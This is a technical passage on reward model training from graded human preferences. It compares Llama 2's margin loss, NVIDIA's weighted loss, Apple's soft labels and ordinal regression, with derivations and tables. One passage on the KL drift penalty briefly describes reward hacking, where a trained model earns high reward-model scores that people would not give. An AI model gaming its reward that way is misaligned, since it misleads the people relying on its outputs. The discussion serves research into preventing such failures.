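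Nearly 4,000 judgments without one dissent is implausible for human raters, and NVIDIA's filtering probably explains it. If no two grades for a pair may differ by more than two points, a rater can dissent only when everyone else chose "slightly better". Once anyone gives a 2, the lowest grade allowed is a 1 for the same response. Khorasani and colleagues also found that every vote agreed with the averaged label whenever that label was not a tie, as such a limit would guarantee. The rise from 96% to 100% may therefore reflect NVIDIA's rule rather than the raters' behaviour. Repeating the test on unfiltered votes would settle whether it does.

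Even if strong grades clearly predicted agreement, that would not show whether grades measure the size of the difference between responses. Khorasani and colleagues use a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the probability of a choice is σ(gap / q), where the gap is the difference in quality between the two responses and q is the amount of noise in judgments on a given prompt. A gap of 2 with a noise level of 2 gives the same 73% majority as a gap of 1 with a noise level of 1. Strong grades could therefore predict agreement because the responses differ more or because the prompt is easier to judge, and Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

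### Changes in the pool of responses

The mix of grades changes as models improve. Touvron and colleagues report that the share of "significantly better" pairs in the Llama 2 data fell as the lowest grade became more common. Later batches were also much larger, with the last three containing 45% of all comparisons, so the full dataset is weighted toward the period when strong grades were rarer.

If raters apply a fixed standard, this shift doesn't make their ratings inconsistent. But people may judge a difference against the other pairs they have recently seen. After weeks of nearly identical answers, a rater might call a modest difference "significantly better". Meta's totals don't show which happened, and over the same period its prompts became more complex and it added new raters. Giving old pairs to current raters would show whether the standard had changed.

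### Correcting for individual raters

Some raters may use the ends of the scale freely while others avoid them. If this were the main source of disagreement, developers could correct it by dividing each grade by the rater's average strength, ignoring which response won. Suppose one rater's average is 1.2 and another's is 2.4. A "better", scored 2, becomes 1.67 for the first rater and 0.83 for the second. For the earlier pair of raters who always agreed on the winner but used opposite ends of the scale, this correction would raise weighted kappa from 0.60 to 1.

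The correction requires enough grades from each rater. According to *Diverging Preferences*, MultiPref's raters labelled 225 examples each on average, and HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 raters labelled 75. HelpSteer3's raters gave only about 19 grades each, if three people graded each pair. An average based on 19 grades is imprecise, and the averages of raters who graded far fewer pairs than most are even less precise.

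Dividing by each rater's average strength rating also works only if raters receive comparable pairs. Someone who mostly judges code with clear errors should have a higher average than someone who judges well-written poems, and dividing by that average would remove a real difference. HelpSteer3's raters did not receive comparable pairs, because specialists judged their own subjects. Asking people which of two preferences is stronger avoids the need for a shared scale.

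Rescaling cannot correct a bias toward the response shown second, because that bias affects which response wins. On a scale without a midpoint, a small bias can reverse a weak preference but not a strong one, which would explain why the second response's lead in *HelpSteer2-Preference* came mostly from the weakest grade. The separate helpfulness scores show a similar lead, of 5.4 points. This could mean that the second responses were better, but the raters gave those scores after seeing the same two responses, so the order may have influenced the scores as well. Showing each pair in both orders to different people would separate the effect of position from that of quality.

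## The Llama 2 margin term and why Llama 3 dropped it

For Llama 2, Meta built the strength grade into the reward model's loss. Touvron and colleagues wanted the model to score two responses further apart when raters saw a bigger difference between them. They subtracted a margin m, which depends on the grade, from the reward gap:

margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m) = log(1 + e^(m − Δ))

They tried two sets of margins, one three times as large as the other:

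| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/ unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margins | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Large margins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Pairs in the lowest grade have a margin of zero, so they keep the plain loss. For every other pair, the margin loss at a gap of Δ equals the plain loss at a gap of Δ − m. Under the large margins, a "significantly better" pair with a gap of 2 has a loss of 1.31, the same as the plain loss for a pair whose rejected response scores 1 higher than the chosen one.

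Touvron and colleagues do not explain why they chose these numbers or spaced them evenly. Afsharrad and colleagues point out that developers must retune such values whenever a scale gains a grade or a grade changes meaning.

### How a margin changes a training step

Differentiating log(1 + e^(m − Δ)) with respect to Δ gives

slope = −e^(m − Δ) / (1 + e^(m − Δ)) = −σ(m − Δ)

so a training step pushes the two scores apart with a force of σ(m − Δ). The table shows this push for three margins:

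| Reward gap Δ | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

At a gap of zero, where the model scores both responses equally, a margin of 3 nearly doubles the gradient. The margin therefore acts partly as a weight that gives strongly graded pairs more influence on the model. It also keeps the gradient larger after the model ranks the pair correctly. At a gap of 3, a pair without a margin has almost no gradient left, while a pair with a margin of 3 has a gradient about ten times as large.

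The margin makes very little difference to pairs that the model gets badly wrong. At a gap of −3, the push is already 0.95 without a margin and cannot exceed 1. Most of the extra push goes to pairs that the model already orders correctly, which is one reason to expect only modest gains in accuracy. *HelpSteer2-Preference* warns that the high loss on such pairs could move the model away from correct predictions. The margin can't reverse a pair directly, since the slope always pushes the preferred response up, but it can worsen predictions on other pairs because all pairs share the same parameters.

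Meta trained its reward models for one pass over the data, after finding that longer training led to overfitting. Since the model saw each pair only once, the margin could keep widening a score difference only through later, similar pairs. Suppose the model has learned from early batches to score a polite refusal well below a full answer. The next pair with the same contrast teaches it almost nothing more under the plain loss, but still widens the difference with a margin of 3.

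The loss keeps widening the gap after it reaches the margin, so the margin isn't a target for the gap. The push is still 0.50 at Δ = m and falls to 0.05 only when the gap exceeds the margin by about 2.9. If raters always agreed, the gap would grow without limit, as it does under the plain loss.

### The gap when raters disagree

Disagreement between raters gives the gap a definite resting point, and the margin moves that point. Suppose a fraction p of raters prefers response A to response B, and every vote carries the same margin m. With Δ now standing for A's score minus B's, the average loss is

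−p · log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ − m)

The gap settles where the two groups push equally hard in opposite directions:

p · σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p) · σ(m + Δ)

Writing k = e^m and x = e^Δ turns this into a quadratic equation, (1 − p)x² − (2p − 1)kx − p = 0. Its positive solution is

e^Δ = [(2p − 1)k + √((2p − 1)²k² + 4p(1 − p))] / (2(1 − p))

With no margin, k = 1 and the formula reduces to p / (1 − p). The gap is then the log odds of the preference, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. With a margin, it is larger:

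| Share preferring A | Gap at m = 0 | Gap at m = 1 | Gap at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.55 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.90 | 5.89 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 3.70 means that 98% of raters prefer A, but in this example only 75% do. Anyone who uses a margin-trained reward model's scores to predict how many people would agree will overestimate the agreement.

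The margin loss also can't describe the choice probabilities of raters who must pick A or B. If σ(Δ − m) were the probability of choosing A and σ(−Δ − m) the probability of choosing B, the two would have to add up to 1. At Δ = 0 and m = 3, each is about 0.05. The remaining 90% would have to be the probability of a third answer, such as a tie, which Meta's scale did not offer. Afsharrad and colleagues make the more general criticism that the margin isn't based on any model of how people assign grades.

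In real data, the margin varies with the grade. Suppose raters split evenly, and those who prefer A call it slightly better while those who prefer B call it significantly better. Under Meta's large margins, the loss is lowest when σ(1 − Δ) = σ(3 + Δ), which gives Δ = −1, so B scores higher than A despite the tied vote. A needs about 57% of the votes to score higher than B.

A minority with strong preferences can overturn only a limited majority. When A and B have equal rewards, each vote contributes a gradient of magnitude between 0.5 and 1, so one strong vote can never outweigh two weak ones. Even if all votes for A have the lowest grade and all votes for B have the highest, A scores higher once it has about 66% of the votes.

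The margin moves the scores in the right direction when a minority gives strong grades because it noticed a dangerous error that the majority missed. If the minority simply has strong tastes, the margin makes the reward model worse at predicting what most people prefer.

### Meta's test of the margin

Touvron and colleagues tested the margin with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system to see what it contributes. They trained the helpfulness reward model without a margin, with the small margins and with the large ones, and measured how often each version agreed with the human raters on held-out helpfulness comparisons:

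| Version | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/ unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The small margins raised average accuracy by 0.5 points and the large ones by 0.4. The biggest gain was on "significantly better" pairs, where the large margins added 1.6 points, removing about one error in 13. On the closest pairs, the large margins lowered accuracy by 0.2 points compared with no margin and by 0.7 compared with the small ones. Touvron and colleagues conclude that a margin helps with clearly different responses, and that a larger one helps more but harms accuracy on similar responses.

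We would expect this pattern from the slopes, since strongly graded pairs produce larger gradients and so have more influence on what the model learns, at the expense of close pairs. This suits Meta, which cares most about accuracy on the clearer pairs.

Another change to the loss had a larger effect on Meta's safety reward model. Meta's raters had also labeled whether each response was safe, and Meta added a loss term that used these labels. Average accuracy on the safety test set rose from 63.7% to 64.5%, and the share of unsafe responses that the model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

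### How much of the gain could be chance?

Touvron and colleagues give no error bars, but the size of the test set allows a rough estimate. At 1,000 comparisons for each of the 14 batches, the helpfulness test set contained at most about 14,000 pairs. With that many, the standard error of a 62.5% accuracy is

√(0.625 × 0.375 / 14,000) ≈ 0.0041, or 0.41 percentage points

If Meta had tested the versions on separate sets of pairs, the standard error of the difference between any two would be 0.58 points, more than the average gain.

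Meta tested them on the same pairs, which makes the comparison more precise. Pairs that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. Only those on which exactly one version is right count. If they make up a fraction d of n test pairs, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n):

| Share of pairs on which only one version is right | Standard error of the difference | Gain of 0.5 points, in standard errors |
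|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 points | 2.6 |
| 10% | 0.27 points | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.38 points | 1.3 |

The average gain would exceed two standard errors, the usual threshold for distinguishing it from chance, only if this share were below about 9%. Touvron and colleagues do not report the share. A smaller test set would make the threshold harder to reach.

The gain on "significantly better" pairs is more convincing. If a fifth of the test pairs carried that grade and exactly one of the two versions was right on a tenth of them, the standard error would be 0.6 points, so the 1.6-point gain from the large margins would be 2.7 standard errors. The 0.2-point loss on the closest pairs is much weaker evidence, because it would amount to only 11 pairs even if 40% of the test set had that grade. The 0.1-point difference in average accuracy between the two margin settings is about 14 pairs in the whole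 test set, too few to show which setting is better.

These estimates cover only the variation that comes from the choice of test pairs. Accuracy also changes slightly when the same reward model is trained again with the data in a different order. Touvron and colleagues report one result for each setting and compare both margin settings with the same run without a margin. If that run turned out slightly worse than usual, both margins would look helpful.

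The experiment also can't show that the grades caused the gain. Adding margins increases the gradient on most pairs, which might help in a single pass over the data even if the margins were unrelated to the grades. Training with the same margin for every pair, or with the margins shuffled at random across pairs, would have separated the two effects. Meta also trained on open-source comparisons that did not use its four-grade scale, and Touvron and colleagues do not say what margin these received.

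### Two peaks in the reward scores

Touvron and colleagues also plotted the scores that each version gave to responses in the test set. Adding a margin moved the scores toward the extremes in what they call a "binary split pattern", and larger margins made the split more pronounced. They suggest that developers invest in calibrating rewards, because reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to changes in the score distribution.

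The Llama 2 paper does not explain why the reward scores split into two clusters, but the margins suggest a possible cause. Many "significantly better" pairs probably contrast an acceptable response with one that fails, and the large margin pushes their scores far apart. Pairs of two acceptable responses, or two failed ones, more often have low grades and conflicting votes, so the loss does little to push their scores apart.

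The plot's scale could also explain the two peaks. Meta's reward scores lie between 0 and 1 because the model's raw output passes through the logistic function. This function maps large positive raw scores to values near 1 and large negative ones to values near 0, so a wider spread of raw scores can produce two peaks by itself. If the raw scores follow a normal distribution centred on zero, two peaks appear when the standard deviation exceeds √2, about 1.4. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 3 would increase the share of plotted scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 from 3% to 46%.

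It matters for training which explanation is right, because dividing all the raw scores by a constant easily corrects a wider spread but would not remove two real clusters.

Another of Meta's checks is inconclusive. Touvron and colleagues asked three raters to rate individual responses for quality on a seven-point scale, and found that the final reward models were generally well calibrated to those ratings. But they compared average scores at each rating, and averages can rise smoothly even when individual scores are split between high and low. If half of the mediocre responses score 0.1 and half score 0.9, their average is a reasonable-looking 0.5.

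### Reward scale and the penalty for drift

For the reinforcement learning step, where the size of the scores matters, Meta used proximal policy optimization (PPO). Lambert describes the basic update behind such algorithms as the direction that makes a response more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the response was. A response with twice the reward advantage over the average therefore produces an update twice as large.

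With the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the quantity that Meta maximised for Llama 2 was

average reward − β · drift

where drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's response probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Touvron and colleagues found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores from the reward model but low ones from people.

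If every score becomes c times as large, the objective becomes

c · average reward − β · drift = c · (average reward − (β/c) · drift)

The factor c in front doesn't change which model is best, so tripling the scores has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a third. Meta set β to 0.01 for its two smaller chat models and 0.005 for its two larger ones. Doubling the reward model's scores would cancel out a difference of that size. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that with a looser penalty, the language model earned higher rewards and moved further from where it started. A developer who adds a margin and leaves β unchanged may therefore get more drift than intended, and with it a greater risk of reward hacking.

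Fixed cutoffs have the same problem. During PPO, Meta used the safety reward model's score instead of the helpfulness score whenever the safety score fell below 0.15. A raw safety score of −1.2 corresponds to 0.23, which is above the cutoff. If a margin doubled the raw score to −2.4, it would correspond to 0.08, and the safety score would replace the helpfulness score for the same response.

Developers can avoid retuning β for a simple change of scale by normalising the scores. Touvron and colleagues converted the scores back to raw values and then whitened them (shifted and rescaled them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), partly to keep the rewards in balance with the drift penalty. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) describes the same kind of normalisation, which subtracts the mean of all the sampled responses' scores and divides by the scores' standard deviation.

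But a margin increases some reward gaps by a larger factor than others. Suppose raters give the lowest grade to pairs on which they split 55 to 45, "slightly better" to those on which they split 75 to 25, and "significantly better" to those on which they split 95 to 5. With the large margins, the first gap stays at 0.20, the second grows from 1.10 to 1.78, and the third doubles from 2.94 to 5.89, so dividing all three by the same constant can't restore the original gaps.

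Normalisation can even make matters worse if the raw scores have two peaks. The example below gives four responses to the same prompt, from worst to best, under two reward models that rank them identically:

| | Worst | Second worst | Second best | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, raw | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Evenly spread, normalised | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Two peaks, raw | −4.2 | −3.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
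| Two peaks, normalised | −1.05 | −0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

With evenly spread scores, the best response gets 0.89 more reward than the second best. With two peaks, it gets only 0.10 more, because the distance between the peaks accounts for most of the standard deviation. The language model would quickly learn to avoid the two bad responses but would gain little reward from preferring the best one.

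Touvron and colleagues argue that a more accurate reward model translates directly into a better chat model if other things are equal, but a margin also changes the distribution of scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make reinforcement learning extremely slow if its rewards vary too little. A less accurate reward model with more varied rewards can then give better results. The paper's experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

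This result could count for or against the margin. Wider gaps between a prompt's good and bad responses give the language model more to learn from. But as the language model improves, it may write only acceptable responses to most prompts. If those responses all score in the upper peak, their rewards barely differ and learning slows. Meta's histogram pools responses to many prompts, so it can't show which of these happens. Razin and colleagues also show that the same reward model can suit one language model but produce too little variation in rewards for another. Comparing chat models trained with and without the margin would have answered the question, but Touvron and colleagues report no such comparison.

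Much of Llama 2's training did not depend on the scale of the rewards. For the first four of five rounds, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers to a prompt and trains on the one with the highest score. Meta then added PPO.

### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains the removal of the margin in half a sentence. Meta kept the Llama 2 training objective but took out the margin term because it saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling".

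The statement is evidence that the margin helped Meta less as its data grew, and that Meta no longer considered it worth keeping. Meta had introduced the margin itself and had ample opportunity to make it work. But the statement includes no numbers, and it doesn't establish how large the remaining improvement was, how much data it took to shrink it, or whether Meta measured it on the reward model or on the finished chat model. "Diminishing" also doesn't mean zero or negative. Meta still used strength grades to choose its training pairs, so it hadn't decided they were useless.

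In theory, the improvement should shrink. With unlimited comparisons and a sufficiently flexible model, the plain loss sets every gap to the log odds of the preference, provided the Bradley-Terry model holds. The reward model then always predicts the majority's choice, and no other rule can be more accurate. Giving every vote the same margin widens the gaps but doesn't change the predicted winners. Margins that vary with the grade change the winner only where a minority with strong preferences outweighs a majority with slight ones, and each such change lowers accuracy. A margin can therefore improve accuracy only by helping the model learn faster from limited data, and that gain must eventually disappear as the data grow.

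It is unclear from this argument how much data is enough. Meta had already collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, and the average gain from the margin was only half a point. But reward model accuracy was still rising with more data and larger models, so the Llama 2 reward models were not yet near the limit. The explanation fits what Meta reported for Llama 3, but confirming it would require training with and without the margin on increasing portions of the same data, and Meta has not published such a test.

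Meta's filter, which kept only "better" and "significantly better" pairs, may also have made the margin less useful. Under the large margins, these pairs would have margins of 2 and 3. When the two responses in a pair have equal scores, the loss gradients with respect to the score gap have magnitudes of 0.88 and 0.95, a difference of 8%, whereas those for the highest and lowest grades on the full scale differ by a factor of almost two. After the filter, most of the margin would be a constant that stretches the scores without distinguishing between grades. This explanation holds only if Meta tested the margin on filtered data, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not specify.

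Meta ranked the edited responses above both originals, but the raters' grade described only the difference between the two originals. To use a margin for the edited response, Meta would have had to invent a value or collect another grade. This is a possible reason to prefer a simpler loss, though Meta does not mention it.

Llama 3 also used its reward model differently. Meta tried PPO but chose DPO, which needed less computing power and performed better, especially on tests of following instructions. Since DPO doesn't use reward model scores, Meta used the reward model mainly for rejection sampling, which picks the best of typically 10 to 30 responses to a prompt. Meta also used it to select high-quality training examples, those with scores in the top quarter. Both uses depend only on the order of the scores, so wider gaps for stronger preferences had no direct value. The margin could still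 have helped by improving that order, but this benefit would probably shrink with more data.

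## Using the grade as a weight or as a target probability

Meta's margin widens reward gaps beyond what the raters' votes justify. In 2024, NVIDIA and Apple each published an alternative. NVIDIA multiplies the plain loss by the strength grade, so strongly graded pairs count more. Apple turns the grade into a target probability for the reward model.

### Grades as weights

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA moved m from inside the logistic function to the front of the loss:

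scaled loss = −m · log σ(Δ)

"Slightly better" pairs have m = 1 and keep the plain loss, while "better" and "much better" pairs have m = 2 and m = 3. NVIDIA wanted the reward model to learn more from pairs whose responses raters found very different, without assuming the reward gap must be at least m.

NVIDIA compares the scaled loss to sampling strong pairs repeatedly, since a pair with a weight of 3 adds as much to the total loss as three copies would. The comparison isn't exact, because the scaled loss applies all three copies at once. If they appeared at different training steps, the later ones would change the model less, since it would already have learned from the first. The filters that Anthropic and Meta used are an extreme form of weighting, with a weight of 0 for weak grades and 1 for the rest.

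Only the ratios between the weights matter much. NVIDIA trained with AdamW, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so doubling every weight would hardly change the training. Doubling every margin would have a larger effect, because reaching the same loss would then take wider gaps between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses.

### The best gap when raters disagree

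Suppose a share p of raters prefers A to B, and Δ is A's score minus B's. Votes for A have an average weight of a, and votes for B have an average weight of b. The average loss is

−p · a · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · b · log σ(−Δ)

It is lowest where the two sides push equally hard:

p · a · σ(−Δ) = (1 − p) · b · σ(Δ)

Because σ(Δ) / σ(−Δ) = e^Δ, the best gap is

Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(a / b)

If raters on both sides give the same average grade, the second term is zero and the gap stays at the log odds, so a 75% majority produces a gap of 1.10 whether everyone answers "slightly better" or "much better". Adding a margin would widen that gap. If raters are unanimous, the weight only affects how fast the gap grows.

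When the weights differ, the score gap shifts toward the response with the stronger grades. If A's supporters call it slightly better and B's supporters call it much better, the shift is ln(1/3) = −1.10. If the vote is tied, B's score is 1.10 higher, and A needs 75% of the votes to match B's score, compared with about 57% under Meta's large margins. In general, the response with the larger total of grades gets the higher score.

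NVIDIA's training data never contain opposing grades for the same pair, because NVIDIA merged the raters' answers into one, but similar pairs can still have opposing grades. If short answers were slightly better than long ones in 75 pairs, and long answers were much better in 25, the reward model would learn to prefer short answers under the plain loss but would learn no preference about length under the scaled loss.

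### NVIDIA's comparison with the margin

NVIDIA calculated the losses for eight combinations of gap and grade. The table shows the four with m = 3, along with the push that each loss exerts on the gap:

| Reward gap Δ | Margin loss | Scaled loss | Push from margin loss | Push from scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 4.02 | 3.94 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
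| −3 | 6.00 | 9.15 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

At Δ = 1, the model ranks the pair correctly, but the margin loss is still 2.13, more than twice the scaled loss of 0.94. At Δ = −3, the model is badly wrong, and the scaled loss is about 50% higher than the margin loss. The two losses have similar averages across all eight cases, but the wrongly ordered pairs account for 92% of the scaled total and 82% of the margin total. NVIDIA considers it an advantage that the scaled loss concentrates on mistakes.

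At Δ = 1, the methods differ less than their losses suggest, because training depends on the slope of the loss rather than its height, and the two slopes are nearly equal there. The methods differ more at the ends of the table. When the model is confident and right, the margin loss is over three times as steep as the weighted loss, and when the model is confident and wrong, the weighted loss is almost three times as steep as the margin loss.

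NVIDIA also expects the scaled loss to be more robust to rating errors, because raters make more mistakes on close pairs, which have the lowest weight. Suppose half the pairs are "slightly better", with weight 1 and 20% of their labels wrong, and half are "much better", with weight 3 and 5% wrong. Wrong labels then make up 12.5% of the pairs but only 8.75% of the total weight. The advantage disappears if strong grades are wrong as often as weak ones, and a mistake in a "much better" label counts three times as much as one in a "slightly better" label.

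### Grades as target probabilities

The plain loss treats the rater's choice as certain. A soft label replaces that certainty with a target probability p, which depends on the grade:

soft-label loss = −p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ)

The loss with a target probability p is the cross-entropy between p and the model's prediction, and it is lowest when the two are equal. It has the same form as the plain loss averaged over many votes, with p in place of the vote share. With a target of 0.75, one rater's "slightly better" has the same effect as the averaged votes of 100 people who split 75 to 25.

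For a score gap Δ and a target p, the slope of the loss is σ(Δ) − p. The loss is therefore lowest at a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is finite even if every rater gives the same answer. Training pulls the two scores back together when the gap exceeds that value. For example, if the target is 0.75 and the gap is 3, the slope is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. The margin loss and the scaled loss never pull the scores together for a single judgment.

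Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, used soft labels for the reward model that helped train Apple's language models. Their scale has four grades, and they set a target for each:

| Grade | Target p | Best gap | Push at Δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.45 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.35 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.25 |
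| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

They reason that a rater should be more likely to prefer the better of two responses when the difference is significant than when it is negligible. They report that the soft labels worked better than Llama 2's margin loss but give no figures, and Afsharrad and colleagues later found no consistent advantage.

For Apple's reward model, raters also judged each response separately for instruction following, truthfulness, harmlessness and length. The model had four additional outputs to predict these judgments, and the training loss included its errors on them. These outputs were meant to give the model a better internal representation of what people prefer. Gunter and colleagues report that this also improved accuracy, again without figures.

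Soft labels may also have helped Apple keep the scale of its rewards stable, although the company does not mention this benefit. Apple retrained the reward model after every batch of preference data, and because the targets are fixed, a "significantly better" pair should have a reward gap near 2.94 each time. Apple's reinforcement learning method subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt but does not divide by the spread of the rewards, so a change of scale would change the weight of the rewards relative to the drift penalty.

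Gunter and colleagues chose the targets rather than measuring them, but rater disagreement provides a rough check on their values. If a share p of raters prefers one response, two randomly chosen raters disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If the targets are vote shares and each grade has the same number of pairs, Apple's targets imply disagreement on 29.5% of pairs. Apple (2025) later found that its graders' preferences differed on about 20–30% of the data. The targets are therefore plausible as vote shares, though the mix of grades is unknown and the later data also included images.

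In the same 2025 report, Apple describes its new reward model as similar to the old one, with a preference loss and the separate judgments of each response. It does not say whether that loss still used soft labels.

### When soft labels count disagreement twice

A soft label allows for raters who might disagree. If those raters' votes are also in the data, the loss counts their disagreement twice. Suppose 75% of raters call A slightly better and 25% call B slightly better, with a target of 0.75 for each rater's choice. The average target for A is

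0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

The best gap is then 0.51, less than half the log odds of 1.10. Soft labels thus make the reward model underestimate agreement, whereas margins make it overestimate it. The same can happen with one vote per pair if the model is trained on many similar pairs whose raters made opposite choices.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) bases its theory of graded labels on a condition that rules out this error. The condition, "marginal unbiasedness", requires the raters' targets to average to the true probability that A is preferred. This could hold if raters disagree only because each of them wavers. For example, if every rater leans slightly toward A and would choose it three times in four, they would all answer "slightly better" and every label would be exactly 0.75, while their binary votes would be a mix of 0s and 1s. The condition can easily fail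 if raters have firm but opposite tastes.

Under this condition, the paper proves that graded labels reduce Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit random noise. This result is a reason to expect a reward model to learn more from the same number of comparisons.

Soft labels also let developers keep tied pairs, because a target of 0.5 pulls the two scores together. But not all soft labels carry information about preference strength. Label smoothing gives every pair the same target below 1, and in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) it did not consistently improve on the plain loss.

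### Multiplying the gap by the rating

A rating can also multiply the reward gap inside the logistic function. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, describe a platform where volunteers compare online videos to identify those that recommendation algorithms should promote. Volunteers move a slider, which the platform converts into a rating r from −1 (the left video is far better) to 1 (the right video is far better). If t is the left video's score minus the right video's, the loss is

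log(1 + exp(t · r))

At either end of the slider, this is the plain loss. In the middle, r is zero and the loss is log 2 whatever the scores are, so its slope is zero and the rating does not change the model. But a volunteer who leaves the slider in the middle means that the two videos should have similar scores. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that such a rating has the same effect as not contributing, and they call for a better loss.

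A less obvious problem is that, for the same majority, weaker ratings produce wider reward gaps. Suppose 75% of volunteers prefer one video and everyone moves the slider the same distance |r| from the centre. The loss is lowest when the gap is ln 3 / |r|, which is 1.10 for the strongest ratings but 5.5 for ratings of 0.2. Under this loss, a rating of 0.2 makes the predicted choice nearly even unless the gap is very wide, so the gap has to be that wide to fit a 75% majority.

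Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) solve both problems in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* with the loss Φ(t) − r · t, where r is now positive when the left video is better. The function Φ depends on how people rate two equally good videos. The best gap is the point where the slope of Φ equals r, so a rating of zero pulls the scores together. If ratings of equally good videos were spread evenly across the slider, the best gap would be about 0.6 for a rating of 0.2 and about 1.8 for a rating of 0.5.

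Fageot and colleagues prove that, with a penalty on large scores, a higher rating for a video always raises its score and one rating can have only a limited effect. Tournesol has since adopted these models. The soft-label loss has the same form, with r = 2p − 1, if Φ comes from the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and the scores are rescaled by a factor of two.

### Margin, weight and soft label compared

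A mistaken "significantly better" affects the scaled loss much more than the other two main methods. Suppose 19 raters call A slightly better, and one means to call B slightly better but selects "significantly better" by accident. The scaled loss triples that vote's influence and reduces A's lead by 1.10. With the margin loss, A's lead barely changes, because the gradient from a single vote can't exceed 1 in magnitude. The soft label lowers that rater's target for A from 0.25 to 0.05, which has little effect on an average of 20 votes.

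The table uses 1, 2 and 3 as both the margins and the weights for "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better", and 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 as the target probabilities.

| | Margin | Weight | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting gradient (size at Δ = 0), from weakest to strongest grade | 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 | 0.50, 1.00, 1.50 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 |
| Best gap if raters all give the same answer | No limit | No limit | 1.10, 1.73, 2.94 |
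| Best gap if raters split 75 to 25 and all say "slightly better" | 1.78 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Best gap if raters split 75 to 25 and all say "significantly better" | 3.70 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Push from a mistaken "significantly better" when the model confidently has the right order (Δ = −3 for the recorded choice) | 1.00 | 2.86 | 0.90 |
| A's lead in the 20-rater example, without and with the mistake | 3.90, 3.89 | 2.94, 1.85 | 0.97, 0.92 |

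## Learning the distance between grades from the data

Margins, weights and soft labels require developers to choose a value for each grade in advance. Ordinal regression, a statistical method for answers in ordered categories, estimates those values from the answers. Afsharrad and colleagues applied it to reward models trained on NVIDIA's graded comparisons.

### Thresholds on a hidden scale

Ordinal regression assumes that each answer reflects a continuous quantity. A patient who describes pain as "mild", "moderate" or "severe" feels some amount of pain, and two thresholds divide the possible amounts into three ranges, one for each answer.

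In a graded comparison, the hidden quantity is how much better the first response seems to the rater. Write Δ for the first response's score minus the second's, and suppose the rater perceives Δ plus some random noise. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the perceived difference exceeds a threshold ζ with probability σ(Δ − ζ). A grade covers the interval between a lower threshold a and an upper threshold b, so

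P(grade) = σ(Δ − a) − σ(Δ − b)

The highest grade has no upper threshold, so its second term is 0, and the lowest grade has no lower threshold, so its first term is 1. A single threshold at zero gives the Bradley-Terry model.

NVIDIA's processed grades run from −3 to 3, including the zeros that come from averaging, so they need six thresholds. The table uses −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3 as an example:

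| Grade | Interval | Probability at Δ = 1 | Probability at Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, first much better | above 3 | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 2, first better | 1.5 to 3 | 25.8% | 31.8% |
| 1, first slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| 0, about equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| −1, second slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 10.7% | 1.8% |
| −2, second better | −3 to −1.5 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| −3, second much better | below −3 | 1.8% | 0.2% |

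The ordinal loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded grade. For a grade of 2 at Δ = 1, it is −log 0.258 = 1.35.

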